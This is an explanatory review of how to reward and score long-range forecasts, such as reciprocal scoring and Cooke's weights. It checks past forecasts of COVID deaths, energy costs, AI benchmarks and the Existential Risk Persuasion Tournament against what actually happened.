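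None of these experiments scored forecasts more than a year ahead, and the trial on Prolific covered less than a month. A trial of accuracy pay for ten-year forecasts would need ten years to measure the effect on accuracy, although researchers could find out much sooner whether the paid experts worked harder or gave different answers.

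## Scoring forecasters against each other when the outcome is far away

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. Karger and colleagues designed it for questions that nobody can settle soon or at all, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. In the short-range trial on Prolific, it worked about as well as accuracy prizes.

In the full version, the organiser recruits people with excellent records and splits them into two groups. Members can share information only within their own group. Once everyone has answered, the organiser pays each person according to the squared distance between her forecast and the other group's median.

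Suppose the five members of one group expect an event in 2038, 2042, 2045, 2060 and 2095, so their median is 2045. If members of the other group predict that median for a prize of $100 minus the square of their error in years, an answer of 2048 earns $91 and an answer of 2055 earns nothing. One extreme answer has little influence, because changing 2095 to 2500 would leave the median at 2045.

When forecasters are scored against each other, the organiser can pay them all the same week, which avoids the problems of delayed pay. Forecasters also get quick feedback, though only about each other's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* therefore proposes "shadowing", which means asking forecasters both what will happen in the distant future and what the other group will predict.

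Early payment also helps with questions about disasters. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that will pay a forecaster for estimating its chance of going bankrupt by a given date, but only after that date has passed. She can collect only if the firm survives, so she does best to report zero whatever she believes. The same problem arises with forecasts of a global catastrophe.

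### Why honesty can be the best strategy

Karger and colleagues support the method with a model in which forecasters estimate an unknown number, θ. Each chooses how much effort, *e*, to put in, and her research gives her an estimate that is right on average and has a variance of 1/*e*. She then submits a forecast, *f*. Her utility is

U = −α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − C(*e*).

Here *f̄* is the average of the other forecasts, and C(*e*) is the cost of her effort. The weight α is how much she cares about being right for its own sake, and π is the size of the reward for being close to the others. (The model uses an average for simplicity, although the organiser would use a median.)

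To find her best report, we set the derivative of her expected utility with respect to *f* to zero:

α(*f* − E[θ]) + π(*f* − E[*f̄*]) = 0, so *f* = (αE[θ] + πE[*f̄*]) ÷ (α + π).

A forecaster's best report is an average of what she believes, weighted by α, and what she expects the others to report, weighted by π. The formula in the 2021 preprint omits the division by α + π, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* restores. If she expects the truth to be 100 and the others to average 140, with α = 1 and π = 3, her best report is (1 × 100 + 3 × 140) ÷ (1 + 3) = 130, whereas the formula without the division gives 520.

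A forecaster's best report is honest only if she expects the others' average to equal her own best guess. In the model she does, because nobody has any view about θ before doing her research, so her own estimate is her best guess of θ. If the others report honestly, their estimates average out to θ, so her estimate is also her best guess of their average.

The reward also encourages effort. When everyone is honest, she expects her errors to reduce her payoff by (α + π) ÷ *e*, where *e* is her effort. If each unit of effort reduces her payoff by 1, she will choose *e* = √(α + π). With α = 1, she puts in one unit of effort if there is no reward and two if π = 3, which halves the variance of her estimate.

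#### What happens when forecasters share a starting point

Real forecasters usually have a view before they do their own research, and often they share it. Suppose they have all seen a published estimate of 100, and each gives it as much weight as her own research. One forecaster's research suggests 200, so she believes 150. She expects the others' research to average 150 too, but she expects them to combine it with the published 100 and report about 125. Because she is rewarded for matching them, she has an incentive to report less than the 150 she believes.

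The others have the same reason to shade their forecasts, and if she allows for that, she will shade hers further. With α = 1 and π = 3, she ends up reporting 120. If the reward were five times as large, she would report about 106, and if she cared only about the reward, she would report 100, the figure everyone knew before doing any research. So a larger reward can encourage research while discouraging people from reporting what they found.

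*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes the pull towards a shared starting point as a central difficulty when forecasters can't see each other's reports. This pull matters most for distant events, where a well-known estimate may be the main thing forecasters have in common.

### How forecasters can agree on a lazy answer

Karger and colleagues give an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer.

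It is an equilibrium for all three to say 500 million, because nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. The same is true if all three say 100 million, or zero. If Bob and Charlie say zero, Anna gains nothing from her modelling, and she loses the prize if she reports a different number because of it.

The lazy equilibria disappear if Anna always does the modelling and the other two know that at least one person will. The prize must also be worth the work, and everyone must expect people who do the work to reach the same figure. Bob and Charlie can then win only by saying 500 million. Karger and colleagues note that this holds for any number of forecasters, even if the others don't know who the hard worker is.

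However, one hard worker is enough only because everyone loses the prize if a single answer differs. When pay depends on a median, one hard worker has much less influence. If 11 members of a group say 100 million and Anna says 500 million, the median is still 100 million, and members of the other group do best to say 100 million too. Forecasters therefore have a reason to work hard only if they expect most of the other group to do so.

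Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* similarly argues that good forecasters will copy the bad answer if they expect many of the others to be bad forecasters. Using superforecasters helps because they know each other's track records, and each knows that the others know them.

### Bias, private information, laziness and collusion

Karger and colleagues discuss four ways in which forecasters might depart from honest, careful work.

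A forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic about pandemics has reason to give an optimistic forecast herself. Karger and colleagues reply that betting on superforecasters being biased would be unwise, since they have proved well calibrated on many kinds of question. That is reasonable for questions like those in their track records, which were mostly short-range. If both groups share a bias about distant events, nobody loses money and the bias can't be detected from the scores.

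Private information is harder to handle. A forecaster who has read an untranslated article has reason to ignore it if she thinks the other group won't find it. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

The arithmetic is right, but people who read the same sources don't have independent chances. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody in the group reads the article's language, and otherwise each member has a 20% chance of finding the article. Each person's chance is still 10%, but the group now misses it about half the time. If the 50 people instead form five sets of ten, and everyone in a set reads exactly the same things, the group has only five independent chances and misses the article 59% of the time. Even one person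 finding the article may not be enough, because the median forecast will hardly move unless she persuades her teammates.

Laziness doesn't show up in the scores, since two lazy groups can agree as closely as two hard-working ones. Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to group discussions, and having outside judges reward the best explanations. These measures may well work, but an organiser could also use them with forecasters who are paid a flat fee.

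A forecaster could easily collude with a friend in the other group who told her its median. To prevent this, Karger and colleagues would keep membership anonymous, monitor discussions and use more than two groups. Astral Codex Ten doubts that this would stop a determined cheat, but notes that people could cheat in any tournament and most tournaments work anyway.

### Two teams forecast the effects of COVID-19 policies

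In summer 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen proven forecasters to estimate how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and in 2021. The teams also estimated how many would die if the government immediately adopted one of 11 policies or one of two policy bundles. Forecasters worked alone for four days, then shared ideas on their team's message board for the rest of the two-week exercise. They gave five quantile forecasts for each question and were paid a fee for taking part and a bonus for being close to the other team's medians.

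The researchers specified immediate adoption because ordinary conditional questions can mislead. A government is more likely to require masks when an epidemic is severe. A forecaster might therefore expect more deaths if there is a mandate, even though she thinks masks save lives. Telling her to assume the policy starts now, with everything else unchanged, avoids this problem.

The table shows some of the combined results for 2020. The third column is the median forecast without each policy minus the median forecast with it, and the last column is the median forecast of the reduction itself.

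| Policy | Median forecast of deaths in 2020 | Difference between the medians | Median forecast of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 285,000 | none | none |
| Three-week stay-at-home order, mask mandate and free masks together | 236,188 | 48,812 | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 250,000 | 35,000 | 27,500 |
| Federal mask mandate | 255,000 | 30,000 | 20,750 |
| Free masks for everyone | 260,000 | 25,000 | 16,500 |
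| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 273,000 | 12,000 | 7,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 270,000 | 15,000 | 0 |

The forecasters expected the bundle to save fewer lives than the combined total for its individual policies, which makes sense if people who stay at home have less use for masks. The ranking of the weakest policies depends on the calculation, with the vaccine prize ranking above the ban on large gatherings in the third column but last in the fourth.

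#### What the teams' agreement can show

The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They agreed less about the 25% and 75% quantiles for 2020, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.74. So the results didn't depend much on which dozen forecasters answered. But the forecasters were paid for agreeing and could read the same epidemiological models, so they might have agreed on wrong answers.

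Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' rankings of policies with later research, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government did not adopt. The forecasters' low ranking of limits on large gatherings matched a study of 114 areas in Europe, which found that these limits were among the least effective measures. But the forecasters had ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their study was stricter than most real ones.

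Astral Codex Ten compared the forecasts with another study, by Jan Brauner and colleagues, and offered a different explanation. The study measured what stay-at-home orders added to other restrictions, whereas the forecasters estimated the orders' total effect. Astral Codex Ten also warned that even perfect agreement with that study would prove little, because forecasters looking for the best evidence might have found the study and copied its results.

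The forecasts of total deaths for 2020 and 2021 can be checked directly, and both were much too low. The United States reported just under 379,000 deaths for 2020, compared with a median forecast of 285,000. The outcome was also above the forecasters' 75% quantile of 333,000, though Karger and colleagues describe it as close to that quantile. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and the forecasters gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths. The country had already reported almost 317,000 by 29 September.

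The 2021 forecast was made about 17 months ahead, further than any other checkable forecast in the two studies. It is one forecast about one epidemic, with no comparison group, so it can't show whether paying for accuracy or paying a flat fee would have produced a better answer. But under reciprocal scoring, forecasters could earn nearly the full bonus for a number that was off by more than 200,000 deaths if the other team made the same mistake. No published experiment seems to have compared reciprocal scoring with other rewards over more than a year, although the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have since used it for long-range questions.

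#### Did the forecasters report what they believed?

After the tournament, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes had not. Those seven estimated the average gap between their beliefs and their reports at 15%.

When asked why, seven of the 19 said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked. So even forecasters chosen for their skill and integrity responded to some of the temptations that Karger and colleagues had predicted.

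### Other ways to score without an outcome

The simplest of reciprocal scoring's many relatives is output agreement, which pays people for giving the same answer. It became known through a 2004 computer game in which two strangers earned points for labelling a picture with the same word. Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. The methods in the table are meant to give people a reason to report the more specific answer.

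| Method | What each person reports | What determines her pay | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | A forecast | The other group's median | Two skilled groups that expect each other to work hard |
| Bayesian truth serum | Her own answer and a prediction of everyone's answers | Whether her answer is more common than people predicted, and how well she predicted | Many respondents with the same starting beliefs |
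| Choice-matching | Her own answer and a prediction of everyone's answers | Her prediction and those of people who gave the same answer | People with the same opinion who expect the same of others |
| Proxy scoring | A probability | A stand-in for the outcome, such as an adjusted average | A stand-in that is right on average |
| Self-resolving market | A probability, after seeing earlier ones | The final forecast | Many later forecasters with independent information |

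#### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Drazen Prelec introduced Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Suppose 40% of respondents say that an event will happen by 2050, but the typical prediction was that only 25% would say so. Those respondents each earn log(0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 0.47. The other 60% gave an answer that the group had expected from 75%, so they each earn log(0.60 ÷ 0.75) = −0.22. Everyone also earns points for predicting the percentages well.

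The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who expects the event by 2050 will tend to think more people agree with her than the rest of the group supposes. She therefore expects her honest answer to be surprisingly common, even if it is a minority view. This gives her a reason to be honest, but a surprisingly common belief can still be wrong. Morgan Frank and colleagues found in 2017 that the method made answers to online surveys more honest.

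Choice-matching, which Jakša Cvitanić and colleagues proposed in 2019, also asks people to choose an answer and predict what everyone else will choose. Part of each person's pay depends on the predictions of those who chose the same answer. Someone who expects people who share her opinion to predict as she does will want her pay to depend on their predictions, so she should answer honestly. Both methods suit multiple-choice questions better than open-ended ones about dates.

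#### Replacing the outcome with an estimate

In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) replace the outcome in an ordinary scoring formula with a stand-in. With a squared penalty, a forecaster does best to report the average value she expects the stand-in to take. If she believes an event has a 70% chance but expects the stand-in to average 60%, she does best to report 60%. The rule therefore rewards honesty only if she thinks the stand-in is unbiased.

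According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), Witkowski and colleagues recommended using the average forecast, pushed further from 50%, because evidence suggested that it was close to unbiased. They tested the method on geopolitical tournament data and found it competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions. Lehmann describes a 2025 experiment on unlikely events in which proxy scoring improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. But an adjustment that works on questions that resolve soon could fail on questions that won't resolve for decades.

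Surrogate scoring, a related method, uses a stand-in for the outcome that is sometimes wrong and corrects for its error rate. Suppose the stand-in gives the wrong yes-or-no answer 20% of the time, and a forecaster gives the event a 70% chance. Her corrected penalty is −0.043 if the stand-in's answer is yes and 0.623 if it is no. If the event happens, her average penalty is 0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09, which equals her Brier score. *Replication Markets* (2020) applies the method to forecasts of whether scientific findings would replicate, and notes that the remaining challenge is to find a stand-in with known error rates. For events decades away, nobody can measure those rates directly.

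#### Letting later forecasters settle the question

In a self-resolving market, participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organiser pays participants according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, using the final forecast in place of the actual outcome. The last few participants receive a flat fee instead, but nobody knows in advance who they will be.

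If the previous forecast was *q*₀, a participant's own is *q* and the final one is *r*, she earns

*r* × log(*q* ÷ *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × log((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)).

Someone who raises the forecast from 40% to 60% earns 0.16 if the market ends at 70%, and loses 0.08 if it ends back at 40%. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody subject to the formula earns anything, so agreeing without effort is less attractive than in Anna's game.

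Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if enough people forecast between each participant and the final forecaster. The information from those later forecasts then outweighs any attempt to mislead the final forecaster. But the proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs, reasons perfectly and brings independent evidence about the outcome. Ten experts who rely on the same report about 2060 don't bring independent evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the market on real people, and they called for experiments that include long-term economic forecasts.

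Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for scoring answers without knowing the truth and found the evidence for them limited and generally weak. Many are hard to test because participants don't understand how their answers affect their pay. Lehmann also points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only some chance of checking an answer. For example, an organiser could ask whether ten studies will replicate and then repeat just one.

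Astral Codex Ten discusses a different compromise, in which forecasters wait a few years instead of decades. To forecast whether the United States will have a larger economy than China in 2100, people could bet now on what a market's forecast will be in five years. Traders in that market would bet on the next one, and so on until 2095, when they would bet on the outcome. Today's traders could collect their winnings within five years, after some new evidence had arrived. But if people are likely to be making the same mistakes in five years, traders can make money by predicting those mistakes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has similar questions, whose answers depend on what its members later agree on.

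## Long-range forecasts that have since been checked

Researchers can score forecasters against each other without waiting for an outcome, but they need the outcome to judge how accurate the forecasts were. Open Philanthropy's review found that many old long-range forecasts can't be scored because of vague wording or missing data, but researchers have scored some about energy costs, threats to humanity, and the spread of nuclear weapons.

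### What energy specialists expected

Governments that fund research into solar cells or nuclear reactors want to know how much cheaper these technologies might become. Several universities and institutes have asked specialists, using expert elicitation, a structured interview or questionnaire that collects probabilities instead of a single best guess. The specialists were not paid for accuracy. They forecast costs for years between 2020 and 2050, so a payment based on the outcome would often have come decades later.

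Verdolini, Diaz Anadón and colleagues, in *Future Prospects for Energy Technologies*, describe how these studies are run. A research team chooses a quantity and a target year, recruits experts, tests the questions on a few of them, and then collects answers in person, online or by post. The quantity has to pass a "clarity test", meaning that everyone could agree on its value once the date arrives. In most studies, the team also tells experts to assume a certain level of public research spending. This helps with planning a budget but makes the forecasts harder to check. If an expert forecasts the cost of solar power assuming that research spending doubles, and spending doesn't double, the actual cost can't show whether she was right.

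In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared elicited forecasts with actual costs in 2019. They had both for only six technologies, and the longest horizon was ten years. As a benchmark, they calculated what four simple trend models would have predicted from the data available at various past dates.

Some of these models use Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. At 20%, a panel that costs $100 today will cost $51 after three doublings (100 × 0.8³). Others use Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. At 10% a year, $100 becomes $35 after ten years.

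The range between a forecast's 5% and 95% quantiles should contain the outcome nine times in ten. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the specialists' did, and the models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But both methods' median forecasts were too high for five technologies, because costs fell faster than either past data or expert opinion had suggested.

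In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the researchers warn against concluding that models are generally better than specialists. Their sample included few technologies, and the costs of energy technologies tend to move together. The models also had an advantage over the specialists because Meng and colleagues ran them in retrospect, so nobody had to decide in 2010 which trend to trust. A trend model also needs a history of costs, so specialists may be the only source of forecasts for a technology that has barely left the laboratory.

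#### Solar, wind and batteries

Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that solar power in 2019 already cost less than the lowest forecasts for 2030 that experts had made in 2009–10.

Wind power is a useful second case because researchers surveyed specialists about it twice. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* reports the answers of 163 specialists in 2015. *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (Wiser, Rand and Seel, 2021) summarises a repeat survey of 140 specialists about five years later. The forecast ranges cover onshore wind and two types of offshore wind.

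| Survey | Expected fall in cost, medium term | Expected fall by 2050 | Fall with a 10% chance or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 24–30% by 2030 | 35–41% | more than 40% by 2030 |
| 2020 | 17–35% by 2035 | 37–49% | more than 38–53% by 2035 |

By 2019–20, costs had fallen below the 2015 panel's 10% case. The new panel expected future costs to be about half what the old panel had predicted, but it expected similar percentage reductions by 2050. The specialists therefore seem to have updated their starting point more than their view of how fast costs fall.

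The 163 specialists would still have been wrong if they had followed the long-run trend. Wiser and colleagues estimate that in the five years before the second survey, each doubling of onshore wind production cut costs by 35–46%, two to four times the historical rate. Over two doublings, a rate of 15% lowers the cost by 28%, and a rate of 40% lowers it by 64%. Wiser and colleagues say that virtually all forecasts from around 2015 were wrong. The specialists all missed the same fall in costs, so their errors were not independent.

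Expert forecasts of battery prices were also too high. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites 1,100 expert forecasts that pointed to a battery pack price of about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached roughly that price in 2024. The paper recommends extrapolating from trends instead, and forecasts $27 for 2050 based on a 28% fall in cost per doubling of production and production growth of 60% a year. But at that rate of decline, the price falls from $100 to $27 in four doublings, which would take about six years at 60% annual growth. The $27 forecast for 2050 therefore assumes that growth will slow sharply, and the timing of that slowdown is itself a matter of judgment.

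### Better ways to ask about a distant quantity

Researchers have tried to correct the experts' overconfidence by changing the questions, using training and discussion, and giving some experts more weight than others.

#### Asking for quantiles

Of the studies that Verdolini and colleagues reviewed, 46% asked only for quantiles, such as the cost that has a 10% chance of proving too high. Another 36% asked only for the probability that the cost would reach a given level, and 18% asked for both. Asking for both can reveal inconsistent answers, but it leaves the expert less time for other quantities.

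A range also needs its own scoring formula. As the trial on Prolific showed, squared errors can reward a forecaster for pretending to be certain. The quantile score avoids this. For a 5% quantile, the forecaster loses 95 cents for every dollar the outcome falls below her stated figure, and 5 cents for every dollar above it. Suppose an expert sees a 5% chance of a cost below $40. If she raises her figure from $40 to $41, she has about a 95% chance of saving 5 cents and a 5% chance of losing 95 cents. The expected saving and loss cancel out, so she can't expect to gain by moving away from $40.

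Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design*, found that experts gave wider ranges and more optimistic best cases in person than online or by post. Academics and public-sector experts were generally less confident than those in the private sector. These comparisons pool studies that differed in other ways, so interviewing in person may not account for all of the difference. Since energy experts' ranges have usually been too narrow, the wider ones were probably an improvement.

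#### Training

Verdolini and colleagues note that overconfidence grows with task difficulty and shrinks when people repeat a task and get feedback. Experts who forecast costs far into the future face a difficult task and receive no feedback, so research teams give them training materials instead. These typically explain what a 5% quantile means and warn against anchoring.

The best evidence for training comes from short-range geopolitical forecasts. In the Good Judgment Project, Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to about an hour of training in probability, and reported in 2016 that their Brier scores were 6–11% better than those of an untrained group. For technology forecasts, Savage and colleagues ran a pilot in which some forecasters read briefings on the policies and social changes that might affect a technology. Those forecasters gave wider ranges than the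 rest. The briefings address a plausible cause of the misses, since an engineer may know solar cells well and think little about subsidies, but the wider ranges don't prove that the forecasts were more accurate.

Another approach is to ask experts only about what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much it needs customising for each site. Researchers then use past technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs will fall. In a retrospective check on wind and two kinds of solar power, 83–100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. Wide ranges would overlap easily, so this figure alone doesn't show that the ranges were useful.

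#### Discussion and revision

Many protocols have experts answer alone, compare their reasons, and then answer again. Suppose three specialists forecast costs of $40, $60 and $110. If the third has noticed a coming shortage of some material, the others should raise their forecasts towards hers. But if she lowers hers to $60 only because she is outnumbered, the panel will look more certain without having learned anything. Collecting private answers first at least records the disagreement.

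According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best forecasters in that project benefited from working in teams and spent more time deliberating and updating their forecasts. This evidence again comes from questions that resolved quickly, so a team could find out which members had been right.

#### Cooke's weights

Roger Cooke's method, known as the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions, whose answers the research team knows or will soon know. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for perhaps 20 of these questions, as well as for the quantities of interest. Of 20 answers, about one should fall below a well-calibrated expert's 5% quantile, nine between the 5% quantile and the median, nine between the median and the 95% quantile, and one above the 95% quantile.

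If a share *s*ᵢ of the answers falls in interval *i*, and the ideal share is *p*ᵢ, the method computes

2 × 20 × Σ *s*ᵢ log(*s*ᵢ ÷ *p*ᵢ).

The chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom is used to convert this into the expert's calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. Her information score is higher if her ranges are narrower. Her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The table shows three invented experts, who also forecast whether a technology will cost less than $50.

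| Expert | Answers in the four intervals (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | Calibration | Information | Weight | Her probability of a cost below $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 86% | 40% |
| Beth | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 14% | 10% |
| Cleo | 6, 4, 4, 6 | 0.000001 | 2.0 | 0% | 2% |

The panel's combined forecast gives a 17% chance of a cost below $50 with equal weights and a 36% chance with Cooke's weights. Cleo has the narrowest ranges, but the correct answers to 12 of her 20 questions fell outside them, so her forecast gets no weight under Cooke's method.

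Beth's low weight may be partly due to bad luck, since about one in ten perfectly calibrated experts would score 0.10 or less on 20 questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, used 49 studies to test whether luck could explain all such differences. They shuffled the answers within each panel to create artificial experts who could differ only by chance. Real experts differed far more than these artificial ones, which is good evidence that some people are consistently better than others.

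Researchers test whether the weights improve the panel's forecasts by calculating them from some of the calibration questions and scoring the panel on the rest. Cooke's group has generally found that performance weights beat equal weights, although Robert Clemen argued in 2008 that the advantage was doubtful on questions not used to set the weights. Both findings rest on questions whose answers can be looked up during the study, and an expert who judges her uncertainty well for last year's figures may not do so for 2050.

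Cooke's weights also act as a kind of reward. In the long run, an expert maximises her expected weight by stating her real quantiles, and she can receive that weight without anyone waiting for the distant outcome. But the weights depend only on her answers to the calibration questions, so she can answer those honestly and then exaggerate about 2050 without losing influence.

### A tournament on threats to humanity

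The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about the chance of human extinction by 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process designed to reward participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers could wait for near-term questions to resolve and reward accuracy directly, but they used reciprocal scoring for distant ones.

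By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Their horizons were under three years, shorter than those of many energy forecasts, but they included some of the few AI milestones for which anyone has compared specialists and superforecasters.

#### Who saw AI progress coming

Three of the AI questions concerned scores on standard tests for language models. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. Another question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities that participants had given to what happened,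 from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

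Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they are better treated as one or two surprises than as four. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives a ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' forecasts, but that ratio is valid only if the outcomes are independent.

On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the specialists. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the specialists.

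In all of these cases, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The specialists may have understood AI better, or people who work on a technology may expect more of it. The forecasts so far fit both explanations. Readers can't correct for the error by always expecting faster progress than forecasters do, because that rule would have worked for solar panels and language models but failed for hydrogen.

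#### Simple rules and averages

Across all the scored questions, specialists forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could explain. Well-educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants didn't beat a rule that predicts no change or one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have done badly on the AI tests, where scores rose quickly. Questions about AI timelines concern this sort of change, so a method's average over 38 mixed questions may be a poor guide to how well it will predict AI timelines.

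Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between the groups. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

The tournament had no comparable unpaid group, so we can't tell whether its rewards reduced the errors in its AI forecasts. The public participants can't serve as that group because they differed from the others in knowledge and skill, as well as in how the organisers recruited and motivated them.

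### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust about 2100?

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, so it would help if people with good short-run records shared a view of the long run, but in the tournament they didn't. The institute divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

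This result means that accurate and inaccurate short-run forecasters were about equally likely to be worried, so neither side of the debate has the better short-run record. It doesn't show that short-run skill is useless for long-range forecasting. Nobody knows yet whose long-range forecasts are right, so the institute could correlate short-run accuracy only with opinions.

The short-run scores are also noisy, because a few surprises, such as the AI results, affected many of the 38 answers. Noise pulls correlations towards zero. If skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in the scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2 (0.4 × √0.25). Most participants were also well above average, which leaves less variation in skill.

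A long record of success on ordinary questions may not carry over to rare disasters. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, who are associated with the Good Judgment Project, defend its achievements and set out their limits. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the project's average Brier scores were 25–70% lower than those of its competitors. But the questions resolved soon, and their writers chose events that seemed between 10% and 90% likely. Nobody had tested whether the same methods of selecting and training forecasters work for very unlikely events, and the three researchers expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

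Forecasts of rare events are hard to score at any horizon. If the true chance of a disaster is 1%, a forecaster who says 3% adds only 0.0004 to her expected Brier score. If she is paid $100 × (1 − Brier score), overstating the risk threefold costs her 4 cents on average. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers mention logarithmic scoring as an alternative, because it heavily penalises anyone who gives a tiny probability to something that then happens.

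#### Four months of argument

The tournament also tested whether discussion would bring specialists and superforecasters closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. After four months, with rewards for persuasive arguments, neither group had materially changed the other's views.

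Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to face embarrassing feedback. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range, and overestimated how worried others were. If this explanation is right, a longer horizon weakens the threat to a forecaster's reputation much as it weakens accuracy pay. But the extreme long-range forecasts could also arise without this bias, because two people can expect nearly the same AI progress over three years and still disagree greatly about 2100. Similarly, the two trend-followers in the laboratory market agreed about the next price but not about the ninth one after it.

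More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The institute can then check whether people who forecast well over two years also do so over five to eight, and whether those people agree about the longer-term risks.

### Geopolitical forecasts up to 25 years ahead

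Philip Tetlock collected the forecasts with the longest horizons in 1988 and 1997. He asked specialists and generalists how likely certain changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years, including countries acquiring nuclear weapons and borders shifting. The last deadline passed in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues chose these "slow-motion" subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, because countries rarely change in either respect.

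Each answer is a cumulative risk, the chance that the event happens before the deadline, so it should be higher for longer horizons. If a country has a steady 1% chance each year of acquiring nuclear weapons, its cumulative risk is 4.9% over 5 years, 9.6% over 10 and 22.2% over 25.

When changes are rare, a forecaster can score well without identifying which countries are at risk. If 5 countries in 100 change, a forecaster who gives every country a 0% chance gets an average Brier score of 0.05. Giving 30% to the five that change and 4% to the rest improves the score to 0.026. Evaluations need to test whether forecasters can tell the risky countries from the safe ones.

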